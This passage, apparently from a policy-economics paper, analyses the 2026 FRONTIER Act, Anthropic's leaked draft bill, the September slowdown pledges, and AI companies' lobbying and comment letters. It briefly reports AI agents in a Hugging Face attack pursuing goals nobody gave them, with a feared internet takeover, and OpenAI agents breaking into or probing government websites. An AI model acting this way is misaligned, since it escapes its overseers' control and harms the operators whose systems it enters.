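Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), which deals only with catastrophic risk and defines it much as California's SB 53 does. The bill covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and sorts their developers into three tiers.

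| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a risk framework; annual outside audit; registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, with reports at least every six months |

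The revenue figures include affiliates, so Google and Meta pass that test on advertising income alone. A well-funded young developer with modest sales could fall into the middle tier. But a laboratory that spent billions on training and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, even if it used a dangerous model internally. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

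The annual audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework. The licensed verifiers have the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. Each verifier must show the Commerce Department that it is independent of the AI industry, and can lose its license if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected.

"Good enough" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected damage of $1 billion, so it could pass if its expected benefits were $2 billion. The developer would not need to add a $10 million safeguard that halved the risk, because the benefits already outweigh the expected damage. A stricter rule would compare each safeguard's cost with the expected harm it prevents.

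A developer that breaks the transparency or assessment rules can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that failed to publish a framework for 30 days could therefore be fined $30 million, a much stronger incentive than California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

### Emergency orders

The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including one the developer uses only internally.

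Suppose a verifier finds such a risk on March 1. It must tell the Secretary by March 4. If the Secretary issues a provisional order that day, it takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer has until March 14 to request a hearing, and the Secretary then has up to 30 days to hold it and decide. The provisional order lapses by April 18 unless the Secretary has issued a final order, which lasts 90 days and is renewable. Until there is a final order, courts may hear only constitutional claims. They may overturn the final order only if it is unlawful or unreasonable.

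A developer could therefore lose six weeks of sales before a judge heard most of its objections. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years.

The same section would benefit developers, because it would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers could then challenge an action like the export control on Fable 5 in court, if the official's reason was catastrophic risk.

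An order would also cover later models made by modifying the suspended model or training on its outputs. This would matter most to developers of open-weight models, who often build on one another's work.

### Who gains from narrower preemption

The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on catastrophic risk that govern AI developers' disclosures, audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate companies that use AI, and apply general laws such as those on fraud.

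Firms at each layer therefore have different interests in this kind of preemption than in the 2025 moratorium. If an audit costs a developer 50, as in the earlier example, separate audits for three states would cost it 150, so replacing them with a single federal audit would save it 100. Chip designers and cloud providers would gain nothing. An application builder would still face state rules on hiring or lending software, which the 2025 moratorium would have suspended. The theory predicts that application builders will like the duties on their suppliers but ask for broader preemption.

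The saving would be smaller if states accepted one another's audits, but they seem likely to keep adding stricter audit requirements, which would make it larger. California created a system for certifying independent evaluators in September 2026. A Massachusetts proposal would require large developers to hire evaluators every four months. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that closed developers disagreed about the proposal.

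Few companies went on record for or against the FRONTIER Act when it was introduced. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes only members of Congress. Less than a week later, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* quoted praise from a dozen or so supporters, all from think tanks and advocacy groups. The list includes no chip designer, cloud provider, developer, application builder or trade association.

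A company may withhold an endorsement that early because members of Congress usually rewrite a bill before voting on it, so absence from the list does not establish opposition. Still, the sponsors either could not or chose not to advertise support from the companies that would gain most from preemption.

Some supporters wanted changes too. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. The bill leaves a serious gap because it does not delay preemption but gives developers a year to publish their federal frameworks, and the licensed assessments would start even later.

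### The bill Anthropic circulated

In June 2026, Amodei said that testing for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control should be mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to a few congressional offices. The draft let the government block a model, but through a much slower process than the FRONTIER Act's.

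*Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarizes Politico's findings, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft with the House bill. The table combines both accounts with the text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Provision | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Commerce licenses them and checks their independence | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
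| Payment | A developer may pay its annual auditor if the fee does not depend on the result | A developer may pay its evaluator on the same condition |
| Imminent danger | Verifier tells the Secretary within 72 hours | Evaluator tells Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment |
| Blocking a model | The Secretary issues an order, and courts review it later | Commerce must persuade a federal court first |
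| Role of the court | Overturns a final order only if it is unlawful or unreasonable | Decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same numbers |
| Future standards | Commerce sets and updates them | Commerce has no power to set them |
| State laws | Displaces rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Similar, but also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

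Several of these differences favor developers. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argued that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit. An economist would expect this when a company chooses and pays its own evaluator. The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, since developers also choose their verifiers, but a verifier that approves unsafe models risks losing its license.

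The court procedure drew the most anger. A judge would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not require the judge to weigh the harm from leaving the model available.

The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in other ways. Hashim praised its provisions on company security and its coverage of containment failures and AI that automates AI research. Those provisions would put more duties on Anthropic as well as its rivals, which is hard to reconcile with a purely commercial explanation of the draft.

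Critics nevertheless saw it as self-protective. Hashim wrote that it read like "Anthropic's business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns." The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought the company feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone.

Anthropic had good reason to fear arbitrary enforcement after Fable 5. Officials could use a power to suspend models to punish a company for its politics, and Anthropic had already angered the White House. That fear explains why Anthropic would want a court involved, but not why it would want evaluators without standards or a ban on future rulemaking in a bill that would also displace the state laws. Both provisions would lower a developer's costs, as the theory predicts.

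### Anthropic's answer

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that congressional offices had asked to see the company's published policy framework written as a bill. The draft left out some policies that Anthropic wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply.

Cimino said that Anthropic had argued since 2024 that only a "very strong federal standard" should displace state safety laws. He promised to revise the bill to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). These were substantial concessions, because the first draft would have displaced state laws without a strong federal standard.

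Cimino defended the role of the courts by comparing it to existing procedures for workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answered that those hazards are ordinary, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be irreversible, so he preferred to take a model down first and argue about it afterward. The FRONTIER Act's sequence is better because speed matters more for a catastrophic risk than for most commercial disputes. A court hearing within days of an order would protect developers from abuse at less risk than a hearing before every order.

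Cimino also said the draft left export controls and other national security powers in place, whereas Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in* had described Commerce as effectively the only agency that could stop a model under the proposal. If Cimino was right, the FRONTIER Act would protect developers better on this point, because it makes its own emergency procedure exclusive.

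In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace of development. This went well beyond the October draft. But it was an outline, and when Anthropic's staff had earlier turned principles into legal text, the text included a lot of protection for developers.

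### The September pledges

The November essay followed an earlier one that had divided the industry differently. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, 2026, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that the July attack on Hugging Face had shown that a group of AI agents could pursue goals nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet.

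Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes a slowdown easier to verify but does not itself slow progress.

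Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but made no similar commitments. On September 25 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, and three days later it announced it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

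President Trump preferred voluntary measures. On September 29, he and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on frontier model safety. It committed the companies to internal controls, oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

| Layer | Company | 2025 moratorium | September call to slow down | White House accord |
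|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | – | – | Signed |
| Cloud | Amazon | Support (press report) | – | – |
| Cloud and models | Microsoft | Support (press report) | – | – |
| Cloud and models | Google | Support (press report) | Endorsed, no commitment | Signed |
| Models | Meta | Support (press report) | – | Signed |
| Models | OpenAI | – | Support, with a commitment | Signed |
| Models | Anthropic | Oppose | Support, with a commitment | Signed |
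| Models | SpaceXAI | – | Endorsed, no commitment | Signed |

A dash means the evidence above does not establish a position on that measure. OpenAI and Nvidia both favored preemption more generally in 2025.

Nvidia's signature is the only clear statement from the chip layer, and the accord required little of the company because internal controls and auditors do not reduce demand for processors. None of the six signatories only rents out computing power or only builds applications. The clearest objection from buyers is a proposed class action by four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini. It accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown.

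### Who would profit from a slowdown

The subscribers' complaint has an economic basis. Suppose two developers compete for 100 in profit, before the cost of developing their next models. If they move at the same speed, each gets 50. If one moves faster, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Moving fast costs an extra 20 in computing power.

| | Rival moves fast | Rival slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Developer moves fast | 30 each | Developer 60, rival 20 |
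| Developer slows down | Developer 20, rival 60 | 50 each |

Each developer earns more by moving fast, whatever the other does. Both therefore move fast and earn 30 each, although each would earn 50 if they could agree to slow down. A developer that slowed down alone would earn only 20. Even a company that sees no danger could therefore want a slowdown that binds everyone, out of self-interest.

The companies selling computing power would lose the 40 that the two developers stopped spending on speed, and application builders would wait longer for better models. Complement economics therefore predicts that chip designers, cloud providers and application builders will oppose an enforceable slowdown. This prediction helps distinguish the theory from other explanations, but the September pledges barely tested it because no government proposed to enforce them.

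Amodei himself gave a commercial reason for coordination, writing that it would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage." He was probably trying to reassure companies that feared falling behind. Someone who believed that competition was making AI dangerous would ask for the same coordination as someone who wanted higher profits.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when it proposed a slowdown. The leading firm may well want to keep rivals from catching up. But the leaders of OpenAI and SpaceXAI welcomed the proposal, which they should have resisted if it mainly protected Anthropic's lead. They may have expected to save money too, or to lose nothing by making a statement that did not bind them.

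OpenAI's pause is better evidence of a willingness to bear costs than any of the essays, because OpenAI stopped work that its competitors could continue and gave up revenue from a model it had already built. This is the move from 30 to 20 in the example above. But OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Its agents had broken into or probed government websites, and the New York Times reported on September 29 that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings about weak oversight of testing. Another incident could have led to lawsuits or a government order that cost far more than a pause.

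Companies may also have made the pledges to prevent binding law. The accord fits this explanation best, because it overlapped with the FRONTIER Act but included no fines, licensed verifiers or emergency orders. But Republican senators had their own reasons to block the safety bills, and there is no evidence that they did so because companies had promised to regulate themselves.

Anthropic's record is mixed on this point. Amodei asked for binding rules in both essays, which a company trying to avoid legislation would be unlikely to do. But the October draft would have displaced state laws and prevented Commerce from writing stronger standards. Hashim argued that it could have blocked stricter regulation for years. Most plausibly, Anthropic wanted binding limits on the industry but also wanted to limit the government's power over Anthropic, and the second aim influenced the legal text more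 than the essays.

### OpenAI's 2023 request for a license

OpenAI's leaders had asked for strict regulation once before. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of developers that broke safety standards. He also supported independent audits and wanted to spare smaller companies. IBM's representative at the same hearing, Christina Montgomery, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. IBM sold AI applications to businesses, so it was accepting rules on its own layer of the supply chain, whereas the theory predicts it would prefer the rules to fall on model developers.

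OpenAI's later positions count against the view of many critics that it wanted licensing to keep out competitors. A company with that motive should have wanted licensing more by 2025, after DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model. Instead, Altman told senators that May that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI.

The political climate explains the change better. In 2023, senators of both parties were looking for ways to regulate AI, and OpenAI could shape the discussion by proposing some. By 2025 the White House wanted fewer rules, and OpenAI asked for protection from state laws. OpenAI pledged to slow down in September 2026, after public fear of AI had grown and its own systems had caused several of the incidents.

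Altman's 2023 proposal would have licensed AI models. The FRONTIER Act would license the verifiers instead, but it includes the independent audits Altman requested and would let the government stop a dangerous model. OpenAI could have endorsed the bill in July 2026 and asked for amendments, but the endorsements Trahan published that month did not include one from OpenAI.

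## What lobbying filings and comment letters show in bulk

Each dispute over a single rule involved a few companies, and an analyst can bias the result by choosing which disputes to study. Bulk records leave less room for that choice, because companies file lobbying reports every quarter whether or not a bill is in the news, and federal agencies collect thousands of comment letters.

### What a lobbying filing contains

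The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires these quarterly reports. Each one lists the issues and bills discussed, the company's lobbyists, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and total spending to the nearest $10,000. Anthropic reported spending $1,010,000 in the third quarter of 2025 and named four in-house lobbyists, according to Legis1, which sells data on Congress. The outside firms Anthropic hires file their own reports.

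Companies don't have to state their position on a bill in the federal lobbying disclosure form, so the GAIN AI Act would appear the same way in filings by Microsoft, which backed it, and Nvidia, which opposed it. They also don't have to divide their spending by issue. The five largest technology companies also lobby on content moderation, taxes, trade, privacy and online safety, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), so their totals can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. The disclosure law applies only to federal lobbying, so the filings don't cover lobbying on state bills such as California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act.

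Spending therefore indicates how much a company thinks Washington can help or hurt it, but not which policies it wants. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an October 2026 analysis by the government watchdog POGO, reports a complaint by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability," but also notes that some companies favor more oversight. Anthropic, one of the three companies POGO analyzed, opposed the 2025 moratorium on state laws and supported that year's limits on chip sales to China.

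### Spending by layer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to POGO, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

POGO's figures imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter. But they spent only $4.4 million according to *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. POGO may have counted some money twice by adding fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, since a company's own total should already include them. Whatever the reason, totals from different analysts are not comparable.

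Most figures in the table below are from Issue One. The Oracle figure is from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Amazon's spending was about the same as the first-quarter figure in *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (Axios, 2026).

| Layer | Company | Federal lobbying, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | $1.25 million |
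| Cloud | Amazon | $4.4 million |
| Cloud | Oracle | $2.0 million |
| Cloud and models | Google (Alphabet) | $5.3 million |
| Cloud and models | Microsoft | $3.0 million |
| Models | Meta | $6.0 million |
| Models | Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Models | OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Google's figure is the least certain because press reports put it at only $3.6 million for the same quarter. Meta was still the largest Big Tech spender in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). In 2025 it spent $26.29 million on lobbying, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026).

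These spending levels are a poor measure of what each company has at stake in AI rules. Nvidia faced several bills aimed directly at its sales, yet it spent about a fifth of what Meta did. Meta also faced lawsuits and bills on children's safety.

Growth in lobbying spending is more informative. Stan reports that Anthropic's spending more than doubled in a year and OpenAI's nearly doubled, while a group of larger technology companies spent almost exactly as much as in the previous quarter. The companies that sell little besides AI have therefore increased their lobbying fastest, which makes sense if AI rules are the main reason for the increase. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them another reason to seek political support in Washington.

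The topics in the filings have the same limits. Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter of 2026 focused on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Only its public statements show that it wanted tighter export controls. By the third quarter, AI labs were also lobbying on antitrust law. They may have wanted permission to coordinate a slowdown, as Amodei had proposed in September, or action against a larger competitor. A filing would look much the same in both cases.

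Lobbying totals barely reflect some of the most valuable contact with officials. Jensen Huang campaigned successfully for H200 sales to China, for example, but a chief executive's conversations with a president add very little to a company's total. Issue One also points out that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has a seat on a White House advisory council on AI, and describes Huang, Larry Ellison of Oracle and the investor Marc Andreessen as part of the administration's policymaking.

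Companies on opposite sides may hire the same lobbyists. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter, and 31 of them belonged to firms that represented at least two of the six. Demand for such firms is growing, and Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025.

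### Which bills the companies lobbied on

Bill numbers give a better idea of what the money was for. *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a study by Dinesh at Georgetown University, counted the bills and resolutions that eight companies listed in their 2024 filings, using records from the research group OpenSecrets. Dinesh classified a bill as AI-related if its title mentioned artificial intelligence, AI, algorithms or deepfakes.

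| Company | All bills | AI-related bills | AI-related share | Reports on AI-related bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 126 | 30 | 24% | 124 |
| Google | 103 | 22 | 21% | 60 |
| Meta | 43 | 11 | 26% | 38 |
| OpenAI | 9 | 9 | 100% | 31 |
| Amazon | 108 | 7 | 6% | 24 |
| Anthropic | 4 | 4 | 100% | 8 |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1 | 100% | 2 |
| Palantir | 7 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 401 | 84 | 21% | 287 |

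The totals add up the companies' separate lists, so a bill that five companies lobbied on counts five times. Since Microsoft alone listed 30 AI-related bills, the companies together listed between 30 and 84 different ones. The number of reports is harder to interpret, because a company can list the same bill every quarter and its outside firms can list it too.

Dinesh's filter also selects the wrong bills for studying catastrophic risk. It includes a bill on deepfakes in election advertising but would miss the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act, because their names contain none of the keywords. It would also miss the annual defense bill, to which legislators have repeatedly tried to attach chip controls.

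A count of bills leaves out lobbying on agency rules, and in 2024 the Commerce Department wrote the export controls that mattered most to Nvidia. Nvidia's single bill therefore doesn't show that the company had little interest in AI policy. The result is clearer for application builders. Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and companies, spent $17.3 million on lobbying between 2020 and mid-2025, more than six times as much as OpenAI. Yet in 2024 it listed no bill with AI in the title. Dinesh found that it lobbied on defense and foreign policy instead. Palantir's customers include the military, so those bills probably affected its income more than any duty on model developers would have.

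### Campaign money and a trip to Austin

Campaign groups reveal what their donors want more clearly than lobbying filings do, because they announce which candidates they support. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the first backers of Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. The group wants a light federal framework in place of state laws. The first candidate it said it would oppose was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own campaign groups for state elections.

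Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Money from the model layer therefore went to both sides, much as developers had split over SB 1047. But Brockman gave as an individual, so his donation doesn't establish OpenAI's stance.

Broader spending totals are weaker evidence of a firm's stance on AI regulation. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that opposes the largest technology companies, put Big Tech's campaign contributions at $653 million and linked them both to the push for preemption and to federal investigations that the Trump administration had dropped or settled. Companies with so much at stake outside AI would have reason to contribute even if nobody had proposed an AI law.

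Trade associations can also pay for access. In May 2026 the ITI Institute, a nonprofit arm of the trade association ITI, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. In *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, Shaw (2026) reports that the aides met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. The aides included lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force.

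Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft of the Great American AI Act, which ITI praised. The trip is very unlikely to have produced the draft, because 269 pages would take longer than four days to write and Shaw doesn't identify any of the aides as working for either sponsor. The subcommittee's lawyers could still have influenced later versions. The hosts came from several layers of the supply chain, but every layer is expected to favor preemption, so the trip doesn't help test the theory.

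### The AI Action Plan letters

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its planned AI Action Plan should contain. Unlike the 2024 request for comments on open-weight models, this one covered nearly every kind of AI policy, so the responses show what companies in different layers of the supply chain chose to ask for. The thousands of responses included letters from Uber, the security company CrowdStrike and the bank JPMorgan Chase, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. Dinesh lists letters from every company in the 2024 lobbying count except Nvidia, so the comparison below lacks a chip designer.

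The table draws on OpenAI's letter and four summaries of the other companies' letters. The summaries are Dinesh's study, FGS Global (2025), Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025) and Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025). A dash means none of these sources gives a position.

| Layer | Company | Open models | Export controls | Evaluation | Preemption | Infrastructure |
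|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Amazon | – | – | Federal support for research on testing security risks | For | Faster permits |
| Cloud | IBM | Faster adoption of open-source AI | Restrict hardware, not model weights | – | For | – |
| Cloud and models | Microsoft | – | – | Voluntary industry standards | Objected to conflicting rules | Faster permits |
| Cloud and models | Google | – | Diffusion Rule too strict | – | For | Faster permits |
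| Models | Meta | Top priority | Exempt open models | – | – | Nationwide permit for data centers |
| Models | OpenAI | Both open and closed models needed | Keep the Diffusion Rule's tiers, admit more countries to the top one | Voluntary testing with federal agencies | For | Exemptions from environmental review |
| Models | Anthropic | – | Restrict sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China | Government able to test any powerful model quickly | – | Faster permits |

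The companies agreed most about infrastructure. Every layer of the supply chain depends on electricity and data centers, so cheaper power and faster permits help them all. This agreement is consistent with complement economics, but also with almost any other theory of what companies want. The same is true of their shared support for preemption, although Anthropic is not among the listed supporters.

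The companies' disagreements over export controls are more useful for testing the theory. IBM wanted the government to restrict hardware instead of model weights, which would put the burden on chip designers. Anthropic asked for limits on sales by Nvidia, whose chips also power Anthropic's competitors in China. Meta wanted an exemption for the kind of model it publishes. As the theory predicts, each request would burden another company more than the one making it. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta founded, also opposed export controls on open models (AI Alliance), but its letter adds little independent evidence because its founders had already asked for much the same thing.

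OpenAI's letter (2025) called the choice between open and closed models "a false choice" and wanted open models to be readily available in friendly countries. But it warned that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available." It suggested that security rules for data centers in allied countries could ban Chinese models that violated users' privacy and created security risks.

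Such a ban would have protected OpenAI from its strongest open-weight competitor at the time without restricting open weights in general. The letter gives security reasons, including the Chinese government's power to compel companies to hand over data. Those reasons are plausible, though a user who runs DeepSeek's model on an American server doesn't send data to China. The proposal fits the theory's prediction for a closed developer better than anything OpenAI said publicly about open weights in 2026.

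OpenAI counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced by early March. It wanted companies that cooperated voluntarily to be protected from state rules on frontier model security, citing SB 1047 as an example, and to receive classified information on threats. A developer would gain more than it gave up, since it could decide how much to cooperate.

Requests about evaluation can also save a developer money, though they look more public-spirited. Anthropic wanted to preserve the government's AI Safety Institute and have a federal standards agency develop security tests. If the government designs and runs the tests, taxpayers pay part of a fixed cost that would otherwise fall on developers. But such tests could also show that a developer's model is dangerous, and a company interested only in lower costs would have little reason to take that risk.

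Business software companies mostly asked for customers and computing power. BSA, the trade association that had opposed Europe's duties for AI models, asked the government to make it easier for federal agencies to adopt AI and to expand a national program that gives researchers computing power (BSA, 2025). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, came closer to what the theory predicts for application builders. It called for competition enforcement to stop dominant companies from using their power in other markets to control AI, according to Washington Technology.

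All these letters also reflect their audience. The new administration had already promised to remove rules that burdened AI companies, and OpenAI's letter opens with a quotation from the president. A company that wanted strict safety duties had little hope of getting them from this White House. The letters are therefore better evidence of what the companies prioritized within a deregulatory agenda than of what they would accept or prefer under a different government.

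### Did the letters shape the plan?

Dinesh compared the letters with the administration's July 2025 Action Plan and concluded that companies had gotten several things they asked for. The plan supported open models, promised faster permits for data centers and threatened to withhold federal money from states with "burdensome" AI rules. Dinesh argued that the similarities could not be a coincidence, because federal law requires agencies to consider the comments they receive.

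That argument is weak because the legal duty applies when an agency writes binding rules, and the Action Plan was a statement of policy. Many of the officials who wrote it already favored deregulation before any letters arrived. Even in formal rulemaking, an agency can acknowledge a comment without acting on it. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that roughly two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came without any change to the binding text.

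Matches on specific details are better evidence of influence. Meta asked for a nationwide Clean Water Act permit for data centers, and the plan included a commitment to explore one. OpenAI asked for exemptions from environmental review, and the plan included some. Officials are less likely to have thought of such technical measures on their own, though several companies and their lawyers may also have suggested them through other channels.

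Dinesh's claim about open models is less convincing. He credited Meta with much of the plan's support for them, arguing that no other leading AI company had discussed the subject, but OpenAI, IBM and Mozilla all discussed it in their letters. He also said OpenAI opposed the plan's stronger enforcement of export controls. OpenAI did want to admit more countries to the top tier, but it also wanted stronger controls on countries that had let restricted chips reach China.

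### How much evidence companies cite

Comment letters can influence regulators through their evidence as well as their requests. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for cases where well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical information. AI regulation seems especially vulnerable, because developers know more about their models than regulators do.

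Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in comments on 40 federal dockets about AI, which included proposed rules and requests for information. They started with 13,698 comments and removed short letters, near-duplicates from mass campaigns and files without readable text, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its accuracy against 101 documents they had labeled by hand.

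A statistical model compared commenters while holding comment length constant and accounting for differences among dockets and for organizations that commented more than once. The last column of the table multiplies the ratios by the model's estimate for a business comment of typical length, which is about four citations.

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business | Citations in a comment of typical length |
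|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organization | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Businesses also relied heavily on websites, citing 83% fewer research articles and 94% fewer legal sources than websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, which suggests companies leave much of the legal argument to their associations.

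Tran and colleagues concluded that comments alone offer little support for information capture, since businesses did not overwhelm agencies with references. That is a fair conclusion about citations, but a company's main advantage may be information that nobody else has. A developer can describe its unpublished safety tests, or a chip designer its foreign customers, without citing anything. Regulators would find such claims useful but hard to check, and the study would not count them. The study also excluded reports that commenters attached to their letters, so it may have missed some of what businesses supplied.

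The researchers found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how often they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more, as food companies had in earlier research on public health comments. Thirty-eight commenters produced 55% of all self-citations, and only 10 of them were businesses. Of businesses' self-citations, 64% were to preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), compared with 38.5% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and preprints are common in AI research, so it may reflect AI companies' publishing habits more than any attempt to mislead.

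The study cannot show whether a company's layer of the supply chain predicts its stance, because it did not record whether a comment supported or opposed a rule, and it put chip designers, cloud providers, developers and application builders into a single business category. A commenter could cite 20 sources in arguing for a stricter rule or for no rule. Many of the 40 dockets also had little to do with catastrophic risk.

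It also doesn't measure influence, because many of the dockets have not led to a regulation. Earlier research by Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final federal rules in other fields. If the same is true of AI, that influence probably comes from something other than the number of sources businesses cite in their letters.

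## How well layer predicts stance across the cases

Bulk records show which issues companies cared about but seldom which side they took, so a score has to come from the individual disputes.

The table below covers the same eleven companies as the earlier test on the open-weights letter, so that new ones could not be picked to improve the result. Each company gets one verdict per kind of rule, however many bills it commented on. Anthropic, for example, backed several similar state bills, and scoring each one would count the same attitude several times. "Mixed" means the company took the predicted side on one occasion and not on another. "Silent" means it has no recorded public position of its own.

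In the first column, any company that trains models and took a position counts as a developer, because it would have to comply. In the other columns, Microsoft and Amazon count as cloud providers, and Google, Meta and xAI count as developers.

| Company | Duties on developers | Limits on open weights | Chip controls | Customer checks | Preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Silent | Hit | Hit | Silent | Hit |
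| AMD | Silent | Hit | Hit | Silent | Hit |
| Microsoft | Mixed | Hit | Hit | Silent | Hit |
| Amazon | Silent | Hit | Silent | Silent | Hit |
| Google | Hit | Mixed | Miss | Silent | Hit |
| Meta | Hit | Hit | Silent | Silent | Hit |
| OpenAI | Mixed | Mixed | Hit | Silent | Hit |
| Anthropic | Miss | Miss | Hit | Miss | Miss |
| xAI | Miss | Miss | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Palantir | Silent | Hit | Silent | Silent | Silent |
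| ServiceNow | Silent | Hit | Silent | Silent | Silent |

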